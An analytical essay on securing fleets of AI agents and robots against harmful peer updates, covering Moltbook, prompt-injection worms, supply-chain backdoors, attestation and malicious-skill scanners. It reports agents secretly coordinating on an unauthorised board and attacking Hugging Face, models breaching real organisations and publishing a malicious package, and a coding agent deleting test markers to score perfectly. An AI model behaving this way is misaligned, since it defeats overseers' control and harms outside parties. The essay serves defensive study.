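Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. In January 2026, it claimed 32,912 agents on its front page. That month, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) examined the skill that an agent installs to join. Under the skill's instructions, the agent adds an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, its file of periodic tasks. If at least four hours have passed since the last check, the agent is to fetch a certain page from Moltbook's website and follow the instructions there. Willison warned that users had "better hope" the site's owner never turned on them and that nobody broke into the site.

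This resembles the arrangement that advocates of separation want, since one source issues the instructions and the agents cannot write to that page. But the agents' owners had not examined Moltbook's procedures or chosen it to authorise changes. By joining a social network, they had given a stranger a standing right to instruct their agents. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, points out that the site's maintainer, or someone who had taken over the maintainer's channel, could push a change to all the connected agents.

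The agents also read one another's posts, which any agent can write. Irregular describes how an agent might copy a sentence from a malicious post into its own HEARTBEAT.md. The post would soon disappear from view, but the agent would keep acting on the sentence as if its owner had written it. So one agent can change another's behaviour even on a network with no update feature.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* tested how many agents would act on a stranger's post by publishing posts with a harmless link and counting the visits. In less than a week, the link received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of agents, since several agents can share an address and one agent can use several. In its conclusion, Zenity Labs refers to "hundreds" of active agents.

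They also describe agents checking Moltbook every 30 minutes, not every four hours. Irregular gives both figures as the ends of a range. If someone took over the site for an hour, every running agent would fetch the false page on a half-hour cycle, but only about a quarter would on a four-hour cycle.

The test showed that posts could get a large number of agents to take one small action, opening a link. That is normal for an agent that browses a forum, and much less than editing its own instructions or handing over a password. In Zenity Labs' preliminary trials, the agents largely ignored simple attempts to give them orders. The researchers had to work on the wording, and they upvoted the posts from their own accounts to make them look more credible. Still, other agents began to publish variations of the posts, which spread the content further than the researchers had.

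### Worms made of text

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, went further in a closed laboratory. They set up agents on three open-source frameworks, which they do not name because the maintainers were still working on fixes. The researchers sent one message from an account with no special rights. An agent that read it wrote part of the content into a file it reads on a schedule. When the agent next read the file, it posted a similar message in a shared channel, where another agent picked it up. With no human action after the first message, the chain reached three agents on each framework, and a chain that crossed from one framework to another also reached three.

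The experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it would be. Zha and Wang owned all the agents and accounts. Both language models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but these are small models from earlier generations, and stronger ones may refuse more often.

They also varied what the agents on one framework could do:

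| What the agent may do | The content stays in its files | The content reaches other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Removing messaging stopped the spread, as advocates of separation would predict, but it also removed much of what people use an assistant for. Zha and Wang write that the most restrictive setting prevents the agent from doing its legitimate work.

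They propose a defence that leaves the agent its abilities but controls the order in which it uses them. An attack needs three events:

$$W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A$$

The worm can continue only if the agent writes untrusted text into a file, later loads that file back into the language model, and then takes a risky action, such as messaging another agent or running a program.

Suppose an agent reads a Moltbook post and adds a line from it to its task list. The system marks the list as tainted. When the scheduled check runs four hours later, the system doesn't load the list as long as the agent can still take risky actions. A local program may check the file and report that it contains an error, since that doesn't give the text to the model.

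Three further rules cover the cases this one misses. The agent cannot change its most important standing instructions while running. Its free-form summaries cannot go straight into trusted memory. After it reads something from outside, such as a stranger's message, it loses its risky powers. Anything it writes in that state is also marked as tainted, and the model cannot remove the mark.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm of this kind can complete its cycle under these rules, assuming that the system intercepts every relevant file read and never loses a mark. They tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked all their attacks without disrupting ordinary work. They deferred publishing how much it slows the agents down. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email has read untrusted text, and sending a reply is a risky action, so something outside the model has to approve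 the reply. The more often this happens, the less convenient the defence will be.

Their results also complicate the demand for a release system that units cannot write to. Such a system is enough for program code, which does nothing until a unit installs it. But a language model can change its behaviour because of something it has read, so Zha and Wang argue that reading is more dangerous than writing. An operator who wants to separate such agents has to control what they can read as well as what they can write.

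### Channels that nobody designed

Removing the official channels may not be enough, because units can find other channels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

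OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the press coverage of it suggest how long such a channel can go unnoticed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

The agents were language models, and a message from a peer can act as new instructions for a language model. An operator who had written "units have no means of changing one another" in the design documents would have been wrong about these units. Not every message is an update, however, and some 500 agents with access to a board did not take part in the attack. The figures count what the agents exchanged and don't measure how far each one changed its behaviour as a result.

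Anthropic disclosed a different kind of leak on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company's models broke into three real organisations during incorrectly configured tests. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public directory that programmers use to release and install Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. A fleet that installs packages from a public directory depends on everyone who can publish there, including other people's agents.

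Critics conclude that a ban mostly removes the channels that engineers can see. They would rather give units an official channel with limits and a complete log than push the traffic onto a board that nobody watches. This is a fair point about monitoring, but an official channel doesn't stop agents from opening a second one. Unlike the Xerox worms, an agent pursuing something its operators have forbidden has a reason to avoid the watcher.

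Advocates of separation can also argue that a complete ban makes violations easier to detect. If the 1,200 agents had been allowed to exchange 70,000 messages, someone would have had to work out which messages were harmful. If no messages are allowed, the first one is enough to show that something is wrong. This helps only if someone is monitoring for that message, and the week in July suggests that an operator cannot assume someone is.

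### Units that only a neighbour can reach

Other critics accept the dangers but reply that some fleets have no choice but to let units change one another. Shoch and Hupp mention that on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, the computers that relayed data could each reload their program over the network from a neighbour, so an engineer did not have to travel to the site. If an Alto crashed and was left with no program running, nothing on the network could restart it, and someone had to go to the machine. That is a nuisance in an office, but a sensor on a glacier or a robot in a collapsed tunnel may be out of reach of anyone except a neighbouring unit.

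Operators can reduce the need for units to change one another by storing a protected copy of the last approved software on each unit. A unit whose program has become corrupted can then restore itself. This doesn't help if the approved software contains the fault itself, because the unit would restore the fault too.

A more flexible version of the position lets a neighbour carry a signed package from the release system but not change it, as sensor nodes pass on pages from a base station. This version is close to the first of the four positions. Some risk remains because, before it can check any signature, the receiving unit has to run software that listens for neighbours and reads what they send. Part of the G1's trouble lay in this kind of code, the program that handled incoming Bluetooth messages. The operator can keep the listening software small and make sure that it can only store a package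 for checking.

### What to close, and what stays open

A fleet can still share lessons without direct channels if its units can read a shared store but not write to it. Robots report faults to engineers, who test a repair and put it in the store. Under this arrangement, the coding agents in Nvidia's ASPIRE could use the library of repairs but no longer add to it. The lesson about approaching a radio from another angle would reach the other robots later, after an engineer had looked at it.

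Even then, one unit can influence another indirectly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots' recordings shaped the weights that all of them used. If one robot has a badly adjusted camera, its recordings can affect the behaviour of the other 95. Strict advocates would have to give up training on such data and the improvement it brought. Most would probably accept this indirect influence, since it passes through a central system where engineers can test the new weights before any robot uses them. Fault reports call for the same caution, because if engineers have a language model read them and draft the repairs, a sentence in one robot's report could influence what the model writes for the whole fleet.

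Separate networks close the direct paths between units. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, advised Unitree's customers to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. They need both measures because two robots on different Wi-Fi networks can still be within Bluetooth range. Disabling Bluetooth is not easy for an ordinary customer. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real". For software agents, the operator has to look for any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a message board or a shared folder for temporary files.

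Units can also refuse instructions that lack a valid signature from the release system. This works well for a robot's firmware, because the signature can be checked during installation. It works less well for an assistant that reads the web. Moltbook could have signed the page that agents fetched every four hours, which would have protected them from someone who broke into the site but not from its owner, and they would still have received unsigned posts. Irregular recommends signed skills but concedes that properly signed tools can still do harm when the agent reads a hostile message. It therefore also recommends running the agent in a closed-off environment and having each skill declare its permissions in a manifest, as Metere also proposes. If a post then led the agent to try to rewrite HEARTBEAT.md through a weather skill that had not declared permission to write files, the platform would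 block and log the attempt.

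## Whether inspection can find code built to block inspection

The platform can block and log a weather skill's attempt to rewrite HEARTBEAT.md only while its own blocking and logging still work. Each of the four positions depends on similar mechanisms. A person's signature is useless once robots have stopped checking signatures. A validator needs accurate test results, voting drones need a correct count, and a central release system needs units that still accept its repairs.

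An inspection-blocking change is an update that disables, deceives or removes the means by which someone could later examine or reverse it. On a warehouse robot it could take three forms:

- **Switching off a check.** The robot used to refuse packages without a valid signature, and after the update it accepts any package.
- **Feeding a check false answers.** The robot runs version 13 but reports version 12 when the operator asks.
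- **Removing the means of reversal.** The update deletes the stored copy of the previous version, or disables the installer, as Makris warned an attacker could do to Unitree's robots.

Repeated audits are likely to find an ordinary fault. Suppose a monthly audit has an 80% chance of detecting that a robot brakes late. The chance that three independent audits all miss the fault is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. But if the update that causes the fault also makes the robot report normal braking distances, and the auditors work from those reports, repeating the audit will not help because each audit relies on the same altered reports.

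Such a change can happen without an attacker. A robot might turn off detailed logging because the logs slow it down, and the change would pass any test of speed. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Against its instructions, the agent removed the markers that a test used to detect invented tool results, which gave it a perfect score. The system favoured versions with higher scores, so this could happen without the agent intending to escape control.

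### A change that appears in no source file

The usual way to check a program is to read its source code, the text that programmers write. But the computer runs an executable, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can add code to the executable that is not in the source.

The lecture builds on a harmless property of compilers. Programmers often write a compiler in the language that it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the source of the next. In the language C, the characters `\v` stand for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer has to write 11 in its source once and compile it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the newly compiled version translates `\v` as 11.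 The source then no longer contains the number, but every later compiler gets it from the executable of the one before.

A harmful change can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program and put both alterations into any new compiler it produced. The source code of the compiler and the login program could then be clean. A programmer who read every line and recompiled everything would still get the secret password, because the only compiler available was the altered one.

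Thompson had read about the possibility in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was almost certainly the 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system, by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls it the first public description of the problem. Karger and Schell noted that a trap door in a compiler could maintain itself when someone recompiled the compiler, and they considered it practical to build.

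Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's alteration when he tried it on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi that relies on forum comments, describes a colleague who noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. He or she rebuilt it from lower-level code, which removed the alteration without the colleague knowing it was there. If that story is right, an error that changed the compiler's size led to the alteration's removal, and nobody found it by reading the source.

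### Three hidden changes and how people found them

The Stuxnet worm interfered with the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. It also hid its code from engineers who read back the program in the machines' controllers. An early version was circulating by late 2007, but the worm was discovered only in June 2010, after a computer in Iran kept restarting and its owner asked an antivirus company for help. A speed sensor with its own display, on a circuit the controllers could not reach, might have exposed the false readings much sooner.

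The SolarWinds intruders hid their code at a different point, while the compiler was running. They got into the system the company used to build Orion, its network management program, and swapped a source file. The stored source stayed clean, and the company signed the compiled program as usual. Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 installed one. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, found the code that December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

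XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed how an attacker gained control of the project and added a backdoor that gave its owner access to other people's servers. The attacker made a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and worked on the project until the backdoor was discovered in March 2024, mostly improving documentation and translations, answering users' questions and gradually taking over the releases from the one overworked maintainer. Only eight of the 1,020 recorded changes in the data set contained malicious code.

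Most of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data, which are normally unreadable in a compression project. The script that activated it was only in the release package that Linux distributions download, not in the public repository where other programmers review changes. Przymus and Durieux note that release packages usually differ a little from the repository for harmless reasons, so a difference alone would not have alarmed anyone.

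The attacker also interfered with inspection. *Closing the Chain* (2025) reports that the attacker had replaced the project's main contact address at a Google service that searches free software for bugs. In February 2024, the attacker sabotaged Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. In early March, a memory-checking tool began to report errors. Within days, the attacker released a new version that kept the backdoor but was meant to stop the warnings.

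Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had seen some of those warnings. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that failed logins to a test machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and used a surprising amount of processor time. The slowdown at first disappeared when he started the login server by hand, and the code seemed to recognise some debugging tools. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, still traced the delay to the compression library. He discovered the backdoor 66 days after the first malicious change and 33 days after the first release containing it. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Linux distributions, but few systems in ordinary use.

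These three discoveries began with a restarting computer, a break-in and half a second of delay, not with someone reading code to look for a hidden change. Three cases can't show how often side effects reveal a change, because nobody can count the changes that are still hidden. But they suggest that an operator should record things an update's author may not think to fake, such as processor time, battery use and how long each robot takes to start. A separate device should do the recording, because the robot could falsify its own figures.

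The clean-up after XZ took a lot of work even though the backdoor was caught early. Debian stopped its build machines and began rebuilding, since a machine that has run a suspect library may produce suspect packages. The remaining maintainer had to review nearly three years of the attacker's contributions. If a compromised robot had been writing repairs for its neighbours for as long, the operator would have to review every repair it had sent.

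### Compiling the same source twice

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who uses an untrusted compiler. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. Suppose an operator has a compiler's executable, $c_A$, and its source code, $s_A$, and wants to know whether the one really came from the other. Let $c(s, x)$ stand for the executable that compiler $x$ produces from source $s$. In the simplest case, where the compiler's makers used it to compile its own source, the check goes as follows:

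1. Compile the source with an independent compiler $c_T$, which gives $b_1 = c(s_A, c_T)$.
2. Use the result to compile the same source again, which gives $b_2 = c(s_A, b_1)$.
3. Compare $b_2$ with the shipped executable $c_A$, bit for bit.

The intermediate result $b_1$ will look nothing like $c_A$, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave like $c_A$, because both come from the same source. Wheeler explains this with a small program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two correct compilers turn it into two different executables, and both print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another executable, which should be the same in both cases. If $c_A$ contains code that is not in the source, $b_2$ will lack that code and the comparison will fail.

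If an older version of the compiler produced the shipped one, the operator uses the older version's source in the first step and the current source in the second.

Wheeler proves that a match means the executable corresponds to its source, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The independent compiler, the computer it runs on, the comparison program and the route by which the files arrived contain nothing that would alter this particular result. They may be faulty or even malicious in other ways.
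- The independent compiler gives the same meaning as the original to every feature of the language that the source uses.
- The compiler under test always produces the same output from the same input.

A match shows only that the executable does what the source code describes. Someone still has to read the source code, because it may describe something harmful. But source code is far easier to read than an executable, so matching the two is real progress.

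A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because causes other than tampering can produce one. When Wheeler applied the method to tcc, a small C compiler, he found a defect in how it converted certain 8-bit values and a problem with some long constants. He also applied it to two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted, and to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, where it worked only after several failed attempts.

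To stay hidden from this method, an attacker has to corrupt the shipped compiler and every independent compiler that anyone ever uses to check it. Outside parties can run the check long after the compiler's release. A fleet operator using the method checks the compiler rather than each update, so the effort does not grow with the number of repairs that the robots write.

This method does not carry over to an agent that writes its own next version, because it needs source text that fully determines the executable. A language model given the same request twice may write two different programs. With no fixed result to compare against, the operator has to judge behaviour instead, which is hard even when people already suspect a problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that when self-modifying coding agents had picked up an unsafe habit from bad test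 tasks, further self-improvement on clean tasks did not remove it. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the habit had any effect.

### Rebuilding a program elsewhere

Reproducible builds apply the bit-for-bit comparison to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce exactly the same executable. Several parties can then build the program on separate machines and compare hashes. If an intruder on one machine swaps files during compiling, that machine's hash will differ from the others.

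If the compiler writes the time of day into each executable, for example, no two builds will match, and comparing them won't show whether a difference is a harmless timestamp or a harmful addition. Wheeler recommends a similar rebuild before diverse double-compiling, and found that it often fails because organisations don't record everything needed to repeat a build. To use the comparison, an operator has to remove such differences first and keep the exact version of every tool.

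| What the operator does | Code swapped in during the build, as at SolarWinds | Script present only in the release package, as in XZ | Code added by the compiler, as in Thompson's lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the source repository | Misses it | Sees only some odd test files | Misses it |
| Rebuilds from the repository on a clean machine and compares | Finds a difference | Finds a difference | Misses it if both machines use the same altered compiler |
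| Applies diverse double-compiling to the compiler | Misses it | Misses it | Finds a difference |

The result in the XZ column depends on where the rebuild starts. Someone who rebuilt the library from the release package, under the conditions Debian used, would have reproduced the backdoor and seen matching hashes. The rebuild has to start from the files people reviewed. For a repair that passes from robot to robot, that means rebuilding from the text the approver read, not from what the last robot in the chain delivered.

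### Asking a unit what it is running

The operator can use these comparisons to check a package, but not to check what robot 117 has installed. The operator could query the robot, but an altered program may return a false answer. With measured boot and attestation, the answer comes from hardware that the update cannot change.

The robot contains a security chip that stores a value $r$. Each time the robot is switched on, $r$ starts at zero. Before any piece of software starts the next piece, it computes that piece's hash and sends it to the chip, which updates its value:

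$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}},\, H(\text{component}))$$

The chip offers no way to set $r$ to a chosen number or to undo a step without restarting the robot. If a robot starts a loader $L$, then an operating system $O$ and then a control program $C$, the chip computes

$$r_1 = H(0, H(L)), \qquad r_2 = H(r_1, H(O)), \qquad r_3 = H(r_2, H(C)).$$

Suppose an update has altered the operating system to hide the update's presence. The loader sends the hash of the altered system to the chip before that system runs. Once running, the system can send further hashes, but it can't remove its own, so $r_3$ differs from the expected value.

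To check the robot, the operator sends a fresh random number $N$. The chip signs $r_3$ and $N$ together with a private key that never leaves the chip. The operator then checks the signature, $N$ and $r_3$. Without $N$, altered software could save a good answer from before the update and send it again, much as Stuxnet replayed old readings to the operators in Natanz. The robot can still refuse to answer, and the operator should treat that as a failed check.

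Peer updates make it harder to know which value is correct. If each robot may or may not have installed each of ten optional repairs, and every repair is a separate component, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ acceptable values. The robot therefore usually sends a list of all the hashes along with the signed value. The operator applies the same formula to the list and checks that the result is $r_3$. Altered software can't get a false list accepted, because a false list would give a different result. The operator then has to look up only the ten individual repairs and the basic software. But someone must already have put those ten hashes on the approved list, so the check also depends on who may authorise an update.

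Attestation can miss a harmful change because the formula covers only what the software measures. If an agent's program is as approved but its SOUL.md contains a new sentence that turns off its caution, $r_3$ will stay the same unless the designers included that file in the measurement. Instructions that the agent reads from a website after starting are never measured. If the designers do include the model's weights, a correct hash shows that the weights are the approved ones, but they could still contain hidden behaviour.

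The value also describes each program only as it was when it started. If an attacker takes over the control program in memory an hour later, the chip still holds the old value. A correct measurement doesn't help if the approved software is itself bad. A customer with the altered SolarWinds update would have passed, because the approved list would have contained that update's hash.

Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. If an update could change that code, the altered code could send the chip the hash of clean software and then start different software. Designers therefore put the code in memory that updates cannot write to, and keep it short enough for people to examine thoroughly.

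### What no inspection program can do

No program can correctly decide for every proposed update whether it blocks inspection. This follows from the argument Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, used in 1987 to prove that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it is a virus.

Suppose someone claims to have a perfect inspector $D$, which examines any program and always gives a correct answer. We can then imagine a program $P$ that contains a copy of $D$ and uses it to examine $P$ itself:

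$$P:\quad \text{if } D(P) = \text{"blocks inspection", do nothing; otherwise switch off the log.}$$

If $D$ classifies $P$ as blocking inspection, $P$ does nothing, and if $D$ classifies $P$ as harmless, $P$ switches off the log. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no inspector can classify every program correctly.

The proof assumes no limit on a program's memory. A real robot's memory is finite, so in principle an inspector could check every state the robot can be in. This is impractical, because even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states.

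Cohen's result proves that no inspector can accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one. It is often taken to mean that inspection is hopeless, but an inspector can still reject every program it cannot confirm is harmless. Necula's proof-carrying code works this way, so it also rejects harmless programs that lack a proof.

An operator can also restrict what an update may contain. If the robots accept only a stopping distance between 2 and 8 metres, a package can carry a single number but not a program like $P$. Bit-for-bit comparison also avoids the problem. Wheeler points out that no program can decide in general whether two executables behave identically, but checking whether they match bit for bit is very easy. Diverse double-compiling therefore aims for an identical copy rather than an equivalent one.

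The result also does not establish how often an imperfect inspector is right. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled two versions of XZ's compression library, one from before the backdoor and one with it. Language models summarised how the two executables differed, then judged from the summaries whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 flagged the change from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini flagged it from GPT-5's summaries but judged it benign from its own.

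This result is encouraging for finding changes that are missing from the source, because the models compared executables. But it is one famous case that had been public for over a year, so the models may have read about it in training. The researchers also had a clean earlier version to compare with. GPT-5 mini had mixed results and missed the backdoor when it had to do the whole job alone, which is a warning for operators who plan to have a small model on each robot inspect updates.

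Wheeler notes that someone who intends to hide code can also keep testing it with the available analysis tools, revising it until none of them raises an alarm. An agent that resubmits its repairs until one passes does the same without any bad intention. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, this sort of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the functions that checked it. That is a reason to hide the inspector's code and its individual results from whatever writes the updates.

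### Keeping the checks out of an update's reach

If no inspector can reliably recognise every harmful update, the operator can try to prevent unrecognised ones from damaging the checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this approach for firmware, the basic software that starts a computer and runs its individual parts. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) groups the rules under protection, detection and recovery.

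Protection means allowing only authorised updates to change the firmware. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* names cryptographic checks and secured storage as the main tools. Detection means noticing an unauthorised change, for example by comparing hashes. According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a page from a firmware maker, this has to happen before the changed firmware runs. Otherwise, the running firmware could falsify the comparison. Recovery means restoring the correct firmware and data after an unauthorised change or other damage.

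All of this depends on what the guidelines call roots of trust, the components that the rest of the system has to trust. The guidelines cover not only the main processor's start-up program but also storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors, because each of these runs firmware in which a change could be hidden.

AMI also describes three grades of computer. A computer is "Protected" if its critical devices resist unauthorised changes, even if it can't fully repair them. It is "Recoverable" if those devices can detect damage and be restored, and "Resilient" if they meet all the guidelines. If an attacker gets past the defences of a robot that is only Protected, the robot may be unable to fully repair the damage. One that is only Recoverable may keep reinstalling good firmware while the attacker keeps replacing it.

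NIST wrote these rules for firmware, not for agents' instructions or robots' skills. Extended to a fleet, they suggest that no peer update should be allowed to change the logging, signature checks, rollback or recovery system. *Darwin Godel Machine* raises a similar idea for self-improving agents, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

The robot's control program needs to run without permission to write to the protected parts. A written rule is not enough, since the agent in that project ignored a written instruction. The installer could reject packages that list a protected file, but an accepted program could still change the file while running. Ideally the protected parts run on a separate processor with its own storage, so that a flaw in the main operating system doesn't give access to them.

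An update can still remove records from a log without editing them, by flooding the log with new entries. Suppose the log holds a million entries and then overwrites the oldest. At one entry a second, it covers more than eleven days. If an update makes the robot report 10,000 trivial events a second, the log covers only the last 100 seconds, and the record of the update's installation is soon overwritten. The logging system therefore has to limit how much each program can write, and it should send copies of the entries to a machine that the robot cannot alter.

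Supporters of all four positions could adopt the rule, though the burden would differ. It is a small addition for those who want a person's signature on every update, but they would have to decide whether a robot may still carry a signed repair for the signature checker to its neighbour. A strict reading of the rule forbids this, while a looser one allows it if the package is signed with a separate key that engineers keep offline and use for nothing else.

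Those who want machines to approve updates need the rule most. Their plan for the 200 warehouse robots already excludes the update checker and the logs, and would need to exclude rollback and recovery too. Supporters of collective decisions would have to accept that some matters are not open to a vote. Otherwise, five drones out of seven could vote to delete the log of their last mistake. Supporters would also have to protect the vote-counting program and the list of drones allowed to vote.

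The rule would help even advocates of separation, whose fleets have no peer updates, if their units found a channel that nobody had designed, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A neighbour that got in could then change a robot's behaviour but not the log of what it did. Advocates of separation also have to guard against their own release system, since a rule that restricts only peers would not have stopped the altered SolarWinds updates. A separate key for the protected parts would stop such an update from changing them, unless the intruder got that key too.

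The protected parts will also have faults, and stronger protection makes them harder to repair. If a warehouse robot's recovery system has a flaw, a technician can connect a cable and repair it. For a sensor on a glacier, the operator must decide beforehand whether to send someone there or let a neighbouring unit deliver a repair signed with the offline key.

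## Whether changes to instructions and model weights can be checked

An engineer can read a repair to the glacier sensor's program, rebuild the program and compare the hashes. Hashes work just as well for written instructions and model weights, but the engineer can infer much less from a match about what the unit will do.

Approval of an instruction holds only for the language model that the approver tested it with, because another model may interpret the same text differently. Suppose a warehouse skill contains the sentence "Skip the shelf scan when the aisle is clear". One model may take "clear" to mean that nobody is in the aisle, and another may take it to mean that no boxes are on the floor. Two robots running these models can then behave differently with identical instructions. If the operator replaces a robot's model, the effect of every skill may change even if the text stays the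 same.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, give some idea of how much less predictable instructions are than code. They generated harmful skills and ran each one in a closed environment to confirm that it worked as designed. The test confirmed 94.5% of the skills with harmful code but only 75.8% of those with harmful instructions. The second figure even includes cases in which the agent noticed the instruction and refused.

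Weights have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data, the training program and the random numbers it used. An operator who has all three could train the model again and compare the new weights with the original ones, much as engineers rebuild a program to check it. The two sets often differ slightly, because processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and training magnifies the rounding errors. A robot that learned from its own recordings may also have deleted them.

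### How common malicious skills are

Outsiders already publish harmful instructions for agents to install. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about 1 in 627. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. It also found 1,467 skills with a security issue of any kind, such as a password left in the text. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) misreports that figure as 1,467 "malicious payloads".

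Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, add a later count from ClawHub, the public directory of skills for OpenClaw.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share | Where the skills came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Two registries that index public code repositories |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Seven registries, without duplicates |
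| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | ClawHub on 20 April 2026 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Skills that ClawHub had ever hosted, as of early February 2026 |

Much of the difference comes from a few publishers who post the same skill many times. Two publishers account for 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found. Without those two, the malicious share on ClawHub falls from 0.95% to 0.11%, which is below the lowest figure in the table. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history for a test set and had 100 left after removing identical copies.

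The standard of proof also varies. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in closed containers with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers then examined by hand the 762 that did something that needed explaining. A skill that did nothing harmful within the 60-second limit could have gone undetected. Snyk's researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill, so their count of 76 is a minimum. They also included skills that tried to persuade the agent to ignore its safety rules but took "no malicious action per se", which a stricter definition might exclude.

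Counts also go out of date quickly. By 15 July 2026, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's public records. Wang and colleagues tried to reuse the 157 skills from the earlier study but could retrieve only 57, and that study's published scanner detected just 6 of those. The repositories may have changed in the meantime, but the result is a reason not to treat 0.16% as a precise measurement.

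### How scanners read a skill

A scanner examines a skill before a unit loads it. The simplest scanners search for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. They are fast and always give the same result for the same skill, but the skill's author can often get past them by rewording the instruction.

Program analysis follows data through the skill instead. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that told the agent to save the finished file and then always run a "backup" script. The script sent the file to an outside server. The instruction looks like routine, and plenty of honest scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to consider the two together. Their scanner, SCS, does this in five steps:

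1. A language model translates each instruction into statements from a small fixed vocabulary, such as `v1 = read_file("plan.pptx")`.
2. Ordinary software checks the form of these statements and returns faulty ones to the model.
3. The scanner links the statements to the bundled scripts in one graph, which records where each piece of data goes.
4. It gives each piece of data a label and passes the label along the graph.
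5. Fixed rules raise an alarm at dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data entering a network request.

A label has three parts: a distrust level $t$ from 0 to 3, a sensitivity level $s$ from 0 to 4, and the set $c$ of operations that produced the data. When the skill combines data $A$ with data $B$, the result gets the worse level of each kind and both sets of operations:

$$t = \max(t_A, t_B), \qquad s = \max(s_A, s_B), \qquad c = c_A \cup c_B$$

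If a skill merges a secret key from the user's disk ($t=1$, $s=4$) with text from an unknown website ($t=3$, $s=0$), the result has $t=3$ and $s=4$. From then on, the scanner treats the result as both untrustworthy and secret.

The rules are exact, but they are applied to a language model's translation of the instructions. On 400 instruction steps from real skills, five models each translated between 92.5% and 94.5% correctly. If errors are independent, 93% accuracy per step gives a ten-step skill a 48% chance of a perfect translation. Many errors would not affect the verdict, but an operator should not treat the verdict as a proof.

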